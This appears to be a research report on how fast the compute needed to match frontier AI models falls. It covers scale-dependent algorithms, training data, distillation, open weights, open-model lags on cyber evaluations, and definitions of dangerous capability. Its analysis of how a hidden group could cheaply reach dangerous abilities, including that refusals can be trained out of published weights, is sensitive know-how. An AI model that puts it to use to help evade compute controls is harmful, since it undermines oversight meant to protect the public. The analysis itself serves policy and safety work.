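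| | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied fall in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9×10²³ FLOP | 1.9×10²² to 1.9×10²⁴ | 20× |
| Shah | 3×10²³ FLOP | 6×10²² to 1×10²⁴ | about 13× |

A model with two billion active parameters and 16 trillion training tokens would match Scher's central forecast. Shah said he had largely deferred to Scher's choice of model and index. He also thought the measure would overstate what he would call catch-up progress, so his 13-fold figure is somewhat higher than his estimate of the real rate.

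The date has passed, but nobody seems to have published a result. Artificial Analysis has rescaled its index since the two made their forecasts, so a score of 65 is now much harder to reach than it was in 2025. To settle the question, someone would have to find the newer models that match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the current version and estimate the training compute of each. Estimating the compute is the hardest step, because small developers often publish a model's size but not the number of training tokens. Mertens and colleagues had to collect those counts by hand.

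If the requirement fell only 3-fold over the year, the estimate would be about 1.3×10²⁴ FLOP. That is outside Shah's interval but inside Scher's, which is wide enough to include almost every rate in the literature.

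## Whether the gains reach small training runs

The working figure of tenfold a year is based on models that companies and well-funded laboratories trained, many on large clusters. It applies to a hidden group with a few hundred chips only if better methods help small runs as much as large ones. Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the progress between 2012 and 2023 came from two changes that save more compute the larger the run, and that small runs therefore gained far less than the headline rates. Others think most of the progress came from better training data, which seems to help small runs at least as much as large ones.

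### Curves with different slopes

If we plot a model's ability against the logarithm of its training compute, each training method gives a rising line. Most estimates of progress assume that a better method shifts the line sideways, which cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. But a better method can also make the line steeper, and then the factor grows with the size of the run.

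In the made-up example below, each step up in ability multiplies the compute needed by 20 under the old method and by 10 under the new one. The two methods do equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| Steps up in ability | Old method | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1× |
| 2 | 4×10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 4× |
| 4 | 1.6×10²³ | 10²² | 16× |
| 6 | 6.4×10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 64× |
| 8 | 2.6×10²⁸ | 10²⁶ | 256× |

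Suppose a company adopts the new method and then scales its training runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP. The method's advantage over the old one rises from 16-fold to 64-fold without any new invention. If the company's compute grows fivefold a year, this takes a little under three years, and a researcher comparing its models with the old method would record efficiency gains of about 1.6-fold a year. A project that stays at 10²⁰ FLOP gets a fourfold saving when it switches and no further gain.

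### Many small gains and two large ones

A 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions could account for this gain, Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative. They measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.

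| Modern choice | Alternative | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a procedure for updating parameters | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

Each of these changes saved less than a factor of two in compute, and their savings overlap. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the full modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a fixed-size summary, whereas a transformer can look back at each earlier token directly. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. With published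 estimates for three changes they couldn't test (twofold for mixtures of experts, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens), the total rises to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

They therefore checked whether the gains grow with scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million and 20.5 million parameters, and fitted this curve to the best results at each compute budget:

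loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. Its fitted value is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times more compute removes about 19% of the transformer's remaining loss but only 14% of the LSTM's. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. At the compute budgets typical of 2017, the fitted curves give a gap of about 77 times. Setting the two curves equal shows that the gain grows roughly as C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute, so it multiplies by about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in C.

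The smaller changes had less effect on the exponent. A transformer with four of its components reverted to older versions had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, and the choice between AdamW and SGD also made little difference.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between parameters and training tokens. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for this, and in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected it with a model called Chinchilla. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formulas, the two rules nearly agree at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where Kaplan's gives about 270 million parameters and 6 billion tokens and Chinchilla's gives 230 million and 7 billion. At 10²⁴ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives 1.2 trillion parameters and only 140 billion tokens, while Chinchilla's gives 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens.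 Switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's saves no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it cuts the compute needed 3.7-fold at 1.3×10²² and about 18-fold at 10²⁴. These savings apply only to developers who followed Kaplan's rule, and nobody knows how many did.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3×10²² FLOP, the value of their trend line for notable models in 2023, though the largest runs that year used much more. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because these gains multiply, each one's share of the total is best measured by its logarithm, and on that basis the two scale-dependent changes account for 88%. The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, improved tokenizers, many small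 innovations or errors in their exponents could explain the gap.

### Progress at a fixed budget

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same reconstruction gives an efficiency gain of only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold a decade of Moore's law would bring.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the comparison at 10¹⁸ FLOP, using an earlier version of the same results with larger totals. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to the transformer.

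The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of mixture-of-experts models that differ only in compute, which grows over time. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs rises by 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so the rate of progress is zero. Ordinary transformers are the right baseline for anyone trying to match a recent model, since the company that trained it was already using them.

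In an earlier study, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson's team (2025) added three well-known improvements to a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and got a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. Published gains from improvements that need a lot of compute to show their value, chiefly the transformer, range from 10- to 50-fold. But the team tested only one model size and took its classification of methods largely from the literature. One of the three improvements, FlashAttention, speeds up the arithmetic without reducing the number of operations, so the gain in FLOP may be less than 3.5-fold.

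Single changes still usually seem to bring small gains. For example, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the early layers of a network access to what the deeper layers had computed for the previous token. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched an ordinary one trained on 1.38 times as many tokens.

### Doubts about the extrapolation

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the reconstruction extrapolates five orders of magnitude further, to about 10²². In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that the degree of scale dependence might differ at different scales.

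The 3,360-fold total depends on the small difference between two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied that difference by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curve matched to the loss they had measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A cruder way of varying it gave a range of 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress, so the 88% share is more reliable than the total. Better LSTM settings might also narrow the gap with transformers, since researchers have spent years tuning transformers and very little time scaling up LSTMs.

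The 88% figure could also understate how much scale-dependent methods matter. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates can't both be right, but if either is, the 88% is too low.

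The experiments also leave out post-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably helps larger models more, because a model can learn from its successes only if it sometimes succeeds, and small models stop improving at a much lower level. Ho cites Khatri and colleagues, who found that better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. But nobody has measured how the compute saving varies with scale, and Forethought calls the question deeply uncertain.

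The strongest reason to doubt that small developers gained least is that small models have improved quickly. Mertens and colleagues conclude that technical progress has had its largest effects below the frontier. Nanochat, a model by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, a fall of about 600-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides this roughly into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from more efficient use of the chips, 5-fold from better learning methods and 8-fold from better data. Only the better learning methods and data reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

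*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a much larger figure, a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss, or about 2.5-fold a year. Part of this may come from running the same operations faster, which doesn't save FLOP. The switch from LSTMs can't explain either figure, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. The Chinchilla correction can't explain much of either, since it saves less than twofold at 10²¹ FLOP.

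### Better data as the explanation

Beren Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, released about two years earlier, but performs far better. He attributes the difference to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, which are close to what the benchmarks measure. He also argues that a model of GPT-4's size trained on the kind of data used for GPT-3 would do much worse on every benchmark. Nobody released such a model, so forecasters attribute the improvement to scale or to algorithms. Millidge says he bases his case on experience, not on detailed evidence.

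Ho adds evidence from spending to this argument. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI companies, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated environments for reinforcement learning. Companies wouldn't pay this much for something that made little difference. Ho finds the case for synthetic data most convincing, because a small model can learn from text that a stronger model wrote. He also notes that models kept improving over a year in which training compute hardly grew. Scale-dependent methods explain that poorly, because their gains increase only when runs get bigger.

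But he doesn't think that data explains everything. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

Gundlach and colleagues had little chance of detecting an effect from training data, because they compared models by their loss on one collection of text, and loss depends on the text used. A model trained on textbooks may predict random web pages badly and still do better on an exam than a model trained on web pages. From the literature, they concluded that most historical web datasets differ in efficiency by at most a factor of three for training runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, although the developers of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain.

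*Pretraining progress is mostly data* used test scores instead. Its 12-fold saving from data and 3.7-fold saving from model techniques would multiply to 44-fold between 2019 and 2025. When Patel and Han changed both at once, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years. Like the components in the ablations, better data and better techniques provide partly overlapping compute savings. The 1.57-fold rate is also well below the usual 3-fold, and Patel and Han attribute the shortfall partly to gains that appear only at larger scale.

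Data filtering may help small training runs more than large ones. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took random samples of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on the raw text and on five filtered versions of it. With little compute, the raw text gave the worst results. For models of 330 million parameters or more, given enough training, it beat all five filtered versions. Large models could even benefit from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order, presumably because it still helps to see "France" and "Paris" on the same page.

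Filtering discards text that a model could still learn from if it were trained with enough compute, so at some scale raw text becomes the better choice. When the archive is large, that scale is enormous. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for the whole collection of 240 trillion tokens, raw text might overtake one standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Filtering should therefore help at any scale a hidden group could reach, and it would probably help such a group more than it helps the largest companies.

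### What a covert project could expect

The small runs in these experiments are far smaller than anything a covert project would attempt. Eight H100s perform 10¹⁷ FLOP in about half a minute. The 1.3×10²² FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues find the full 3,360-fold gain would take about nine hours on a thousand H100s, or seven weeks on a single eight-chip server. So even a covert project with modest hardware gets most of the transformer's benefit.

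Smaller training runs can also use newer methods that need scale. Josephson notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, the version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million H100-hours. He says DeepSeek's most important techniques work best at scale. A thousand chips would supply 2.8 million hours in about four months.

However, the transformer doesn't help a project catch up with a recent model, because that model's developer used it too. If the scale-dependent explanation is right, the compute needed to match a 10²⁶ FLOP model falls only when someone finds another steep method or when small improvements accumulate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that better learning methods other than the transformer have improved efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. The essay describes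 itself as the quick work of a non-expert, so the exact figure deserves little weight. At that rate, a thousandfold fall in the compute needed would take 26 years, compared with three years at tenfold a year.

A new method whose gain rises steeply with compute would also help a small project less than it helps a large company. If the gain grew with compute as the transformer's did, a run of 10²³ FLOP would get about a fifteenth of the gain available at 10²⁶ FLOP. Each saving shrinks the run to which the next one applies, so the compute requirement should fall more slowly as it gets smaller.

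One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and ban research on more efficient algorithms, on the grounds that the compute required falls threefold a year. Forethought concludes that if most past progress depended on growing compute, the cap would hold better than its designers feared, and the case for banning research would be weaker. But slowing research would achieve little if compute kept growing, because methods that improve with scale become easier to notice. Even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin in 2026, so a group of average skill could also benefit from a published method of this kind.

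Ho thinks methods with large gains at constant compute are probably hard to find, since otherwise someone would have found them. But developers have had little reason to look while their budgets were growing several-fold a year. According to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A company building the largest models would drop those methods, but they could work well for a covert project training at small scale.

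If better data explains the gains, small projects should be able to catch up faster and with less skill, since anyone can download the public text collections. This source of progress might run out, though, because the collections are mostly different selections from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get. The data that companies buy from experts isn't public. Data designed to raise scores on mathematics and coding tests may not help with a particular dangerous skill, so a project might have to produce its own data.

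Small-scale measurements using public data and methods suggest efficiency gains of roughly 1.6- to 2.5-fold a year, compared with the tenfold found by comparing released models. If both are about right, much of the difference must come from things the small experiments left out, such as post-training and data from stronger models. A group with only published text and methods would then gain less than tenfold a year.

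### An experiment to separate the explanations

Millidge proposed training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han did a version of this, but only up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, so their results can't show how the gains from architecture and data change at the scales that matter for policy. The natural next step is to repeat their comparisons at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP.

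If scale-dependent methods produced most of the gains, the 3.7-fold gain from newer model techniques should grow steadily along the grid and overtake the gain from data. If the data explanation is right, the 12-fold gain from data should stay large at 10²³. If the gain from data shrinks while the gain from techniques stays small, small projects would have gained more than large ones, the opposite of what Gundlach and colleagues conclude.

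The results at 10¹⁹ FLOP give some reason to expect surprises. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older and much smaller OpenWebText, though Patel and Han expect that order to reverse in larger runs. The tests would need to cover harder skills than their easy questions did, preferably including some that nobody had designed training data for.

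One run of 10²³ FLOP takes about three days on a thousand H100s. Each combination has to be tested at several model sizes and learning rates, so a useful grid might take a few dozen such runs, or around three months on that cluster. Gundlach and colleagues did their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a much older Nvidia chip.

Reinforcement learning would be harder to include because it comes after pre-training, so its results depend on every earlier choice of data and method. Forethought also suspects that its main value is in helping models with tasks unlike those they practised on, and knows of no publicly proposed way to measure this benefit.

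## Gains taken from stronger models: distillation and open weights

Most real followers have access to models stronger than their own, which small controlled experiments leave out. A developer can distil the stronger model into a new one or use it to write training text (synthetic data). If the stronger model's weights are public, the developer can also start from those and skip most of the training. Each route lowers the compute a later developer needs, in some cases by a factor of thousands, but only because someone else has already trained the stronger model.

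### Learning from a teacher

In ordinary pre-training, a model sees only the next token that the human author wrote. In the original form of distillation, a teacher model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the student adjusts its parameters to match all of those probabilities. After "She poured the milk into the", the teacher might give 40% to "bowl", 25% to "glass" and 10% to "cup". The student learns from one sentence what it would otherwise need many to learn. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, each FLOP spent training a student can yield more ability with a strong teacher than in ordinary pre-training.

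DistilBERT, a 2019 model, needed only 3% of its teacher's training compute. It had 40% fewer parameters than the teacher, which implies that it learned from only about 5% as many tokens. It kept 97% of the teacher's ability on a narrow set of language tests, which is weak evidence of how much of a modern general-purpose model's ability a student could keep.

People now also use "distillation" to mean training on text that the teacher has written, without access to its probabilities. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho calls this usage common but inaccurate. This looser kind is a form of training on synthetic data, and it is the kind available to an outsider who can only read a model's answers.

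### What imitation saves

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, along with several smaller models. It made the smaller ones by further training models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on about 800,000 examples from R1, roughly 4 billion tokens in total. The table gives their scores on AIME (a mathematics competition for American high-school students), MATH (a larger set of competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

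| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Every student did worse than the teacher on every test. The smallest student still solved 84% of the MATH problems, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

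We can estimate the compute used to produce the 32B student. The last two rows below cover one pass through the examples and leave out any text that DeepSeek generated and threw away.

| Step | Who paid | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training Qwen2.5-32B, assuming 18 trillion tokens | Alibaba | 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP |
| Training R1 | DeepSeek | 4×10²⁴ FLOP |
| Writing the examples with R1 | DeepSeek | 3×10²⁰ FLOP |
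| Training the student on them | DeepSeek | 8×10²⁰ FLOP |

The last two steps took about one seven-thousandth of the compute of the first two. A single server with eight H100s could perform that many operations in about four days.

A factor of seven thousand greatly overstates what distillation contributes, because most of the student's ability was already in the Qwen model. Ho finds that the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA scores, and multiple orders of magnitude less than ordinary models with the same MATH scores. He suspects that this difference reflects the particular tests more than general ability.

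Ho's evidence on broader ability is weaker and points to smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and in blind comparisons people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. That comparison understates the gap. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5 mini 145.6, and Ho notes that the mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

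Ho concludes that distillation can probably cut the compute needed for broadly similar ability several-fold, and the compute needed for a narrow skill by much more. He would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

Synthetic data may also explain part of what looks like company know-how. Mertens and colleagues estimated how much ability each developer gets from a given amount of compute. They put DeepSeek at 2.3 times the efficiency of small developers and Microsoft at 60.5 times. Microsoft makes the Phi models, which Epoch AI's essay on software progress, following Millidge, cites as an example of what synthetic data can do. The regression does not separate out help from stronger models, so it counts that help as the developer's own efficiency. Part of Microsoft's high estimate may also come from training text that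 resembles exam questions, since the study measures ability with a multiple-choice exam.

### Starting from published weights

A group that downloads a model's weights can use the model as it is, with no training compute, or train it further. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, an ordinary language model whose weights it had published in December 2024. Epoch AI's database gives compute and ECI figures for both.

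| Model | Training compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 4.0×10²⁴ FLOP | 142.2 |

R1's extra training took about 7×10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to train V3, and raised the score by nine points, more than the difference between GPT-4 and V3. On a thousand H100s at 40% utilisation, the extra training would take about three weeks, while training R1 from scratch would take nearly four months.

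The nine points probably overstate what another group could expect. The index includes many mathematics and reasoning tests, where R1's kind of training helps most, and DeepSeek had already done the experiments needed to make that training work. A newcomer could follow the published method but would probably have some failed runs first.

Even so, this route can produce a model better than the published one, whereas a distilled model usually doesn't surpass its teacher. R1 improved on V3 through reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher. Ho cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert for the view that strong reasoning across many kinds of task typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower would still have to build practice environments and do much of the training itself.

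### Whose compute counts

Researchers disagree about whether estimates of algorithmic progress should include distilled models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, excludes them from its main analysis because it examines how ability grows with the compute of the final training run, and learning from a stronger model distorts that relationship.

They admit that the rule is hard to apply. Companies often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, and even a leading model such as OpenAI's o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Many models from the year before their paper probably learned from some synthetic data, and there is no obvious limit above which a model should be excluded. Adding the known distilled models back hardly changed their estimate. This may be because their method follows the most capable models of each period, which seldom include distilled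 ones, or because the data already contained some undisclosed distilled models.

Scher included distilled models in his estimate of the catch-up rate and called excluding them unprincipled. He argued that once a strong model exists, later developers will use it to generate training data, provide output probabilities for their own models to imitate, and help with engineering. He acknowledged that this depends on access to the strong model, citing Anthropic's reported decision to cut off OpenAI employees from its model Claude.

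Scher's choice seems right for the catch-up rate, but it means his rate describes followers who have a stronger model to learn from. Applying that rate to a group without one would make the group look much closer to success than it is.

Regulators and accountants want to know how much compute went into a model. For a distilled model, Epoch AI adds up the compute used to train the student, train the teacher, and run the teacher to produce its outputs. Current policies typically count only the student's training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the teacher but leaving out openly available resources. A teacher with published weights falls under both recommendations. The European Commission's draft guidelines counted the teacher, but the final ones don't.

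### With a teacher and without one

*Distillation Scaling Laws* identifies when distillation is the better use of a compute budget. If a teacher already exists, distillation outperforms ordinary training up to an amount of compute that rises predictably with the student's size. Distillation is also better if the developer wants many students. If the developer must also train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training is generally better.

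A project with no access to a stronger model therefore has little reason to distil. It has to develop the ability itself from public methods and data, though it still benefits from knowing that the goal is reachable. Ho's example is DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Seven months after its debut, and before DeepMind had published the details, a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the broad outline of the design. The team saved years of research, but not much compute. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4×10²¹ FLOP against AlphaFold 2's 3×10²¹, but it scored 80.3% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%.

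Distillation is also a poor way to take the lead. Ho guesses that imitation helps companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute narrow the gap several-fold but not close it. Mertens and colleagues reach a similar view from a regression in which compute accounts for 80 to 90% of the strongest models' performance.

### How far open models trail

How much a small project can do without much compute of its own therefore depends on how good the published models are. Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI and found the latest date on which that model could still have matched the best closed model. On average, that date was four months earlier. The same measurement for January 2023 to October 2025 gave three months.

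The four-month figure uses a generous definition of catching up. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times on randomly resampled test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's central score must exceed the closed model's, the average lag is six months. The average gap over the same period was 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

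Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because they often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

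In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on cyber attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Each open-weight model got five attempts at 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

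AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the cyber frontier when it came out seven months earlier. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks, and because a model may stall because it lacks long-term planning rather than hacking skill. The ranges also have no defenders.

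| Measurement | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, cyber, internal tests | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | just under 7 months |
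| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and covers the model that followed GLM-5.2. It uses different tests from AISI's, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again since AISI's measurement. AISI thinks its setup slightly underrates the open models, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. It also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. CAISI, the US government's equivalent body, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

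A lag of four to eight months is short compared with the time algorithmic progress takes to bring a frontier model within reach of a small cluster. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, matching a 10²⁶ FLOP model six months later still takes about 3×10²⁵ FLOP, or two and a half years on a thousand H100s. If an open model of the same ability appears in the meantime, a group with that cluster can download it, so the fall in training compute hardly matters for abilities that open models already have.

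Gains from open weights depend on companies continuing to publish them. Alibaba releases most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. Meta, long the best-known American publisher of open weights, offered its Muse Spark model in April 2026 only as a service, though it said it planned to eventually release open versions of its next generation of models. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success with R1. If companies stopped publishing models above some level of ability, a project that wanted to go further would have to start from the last published model and fund the remaining development itself.

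### Restrictions on unauthorised distillation

Developers of closed models have begun to treat large-scale copying of their outputs as an attack. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes such attacks from legitimate use by the intent to extract a model's abilities in breach of the provider's terms of service. By April 2026, Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs.

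According to Epoch AI, MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to train the Qwen students. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Epoch AI lists 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model, about a tenth of its rough estimate for GPT-5. If the accusation against Moonshot is right, Kimi K2.5 also benefited from some of the compute that went into Claude, which that figure leaves out.

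Outsiders can't easily check such claims. One method compares the words and phrases that different models overuse, and its results could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's. Ho is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

The US government has sided with the developers. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, which found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each new generation of American models they distil. It considers this especially dangerous as AI systems start to speed up AI research, and points out that MiniMax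 already credits its M2.7 model with helping to train itself. IAPS also wants targeted government intervention.

Existing law may not help developers much. LawAI, a research institute, concluded that American trade-secret law doesn't seem to cover mass distillation. The closest precedent it discusses is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court let a company pursue a claim over the mass scraping of its online insurance quotes. But that case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code, and distillation cases involve neither.

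Companies can also limit distillation without going to court, by keeping their strongest models private or restricting who can use them. This would leave imitators with weaker teacher models. It would not affect models whose weights are already public, since anyone can keep those and use them as teachers indefinitely.

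## Which capabilities count as dangerous, and whether that level stays fixed

Open weights and distillation let others match a leading model sooner, but that is dangerous only if the model can do serious harm. People who argue that falling compute requirements increase risk usually assume that the dangerous capability level is fixed, so a small group will eventually have enough compute to reach it. Some researchers think the level rises because defenders' models improve too. Which view is right seems to depend on the type of harm.

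### Definitions of a dangerous model

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help someone develop a system that does, or be modified into either kind of model. This definition is broad enough to include models that look safe in ordinary use. A model might be unable to do much harm itself but be good enough at AI research to build a successor that can. Another might refuse dangerous requests only because its developer trained it to, and anyone who has the parameters can train the refusals away.

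Because the definition includes modification, whether a model meets it depends on what people know how to do. When DeepSeek published V3, for example, few outsiders knew the methods the company used to turn V3 into R1. A model that nobody could make dangerous in 2024 might therefore meet Barnett's test in 2028 with the same parameters.

AI companies use narrower definitions to decide when to add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It defines two capability levels in each of three areas. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk and needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented kind of threat and needs strong safeguards during development as well.

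| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without human help |
| Cyber | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
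| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The biology threshold for novices is measured against the tools of 2021, so later improvements in defence don't change it. The cyber thresholds refer to well-defended targets, and because defences improve, a model that meets these thresholds in 2026 might not meet them against the systems of 2030.

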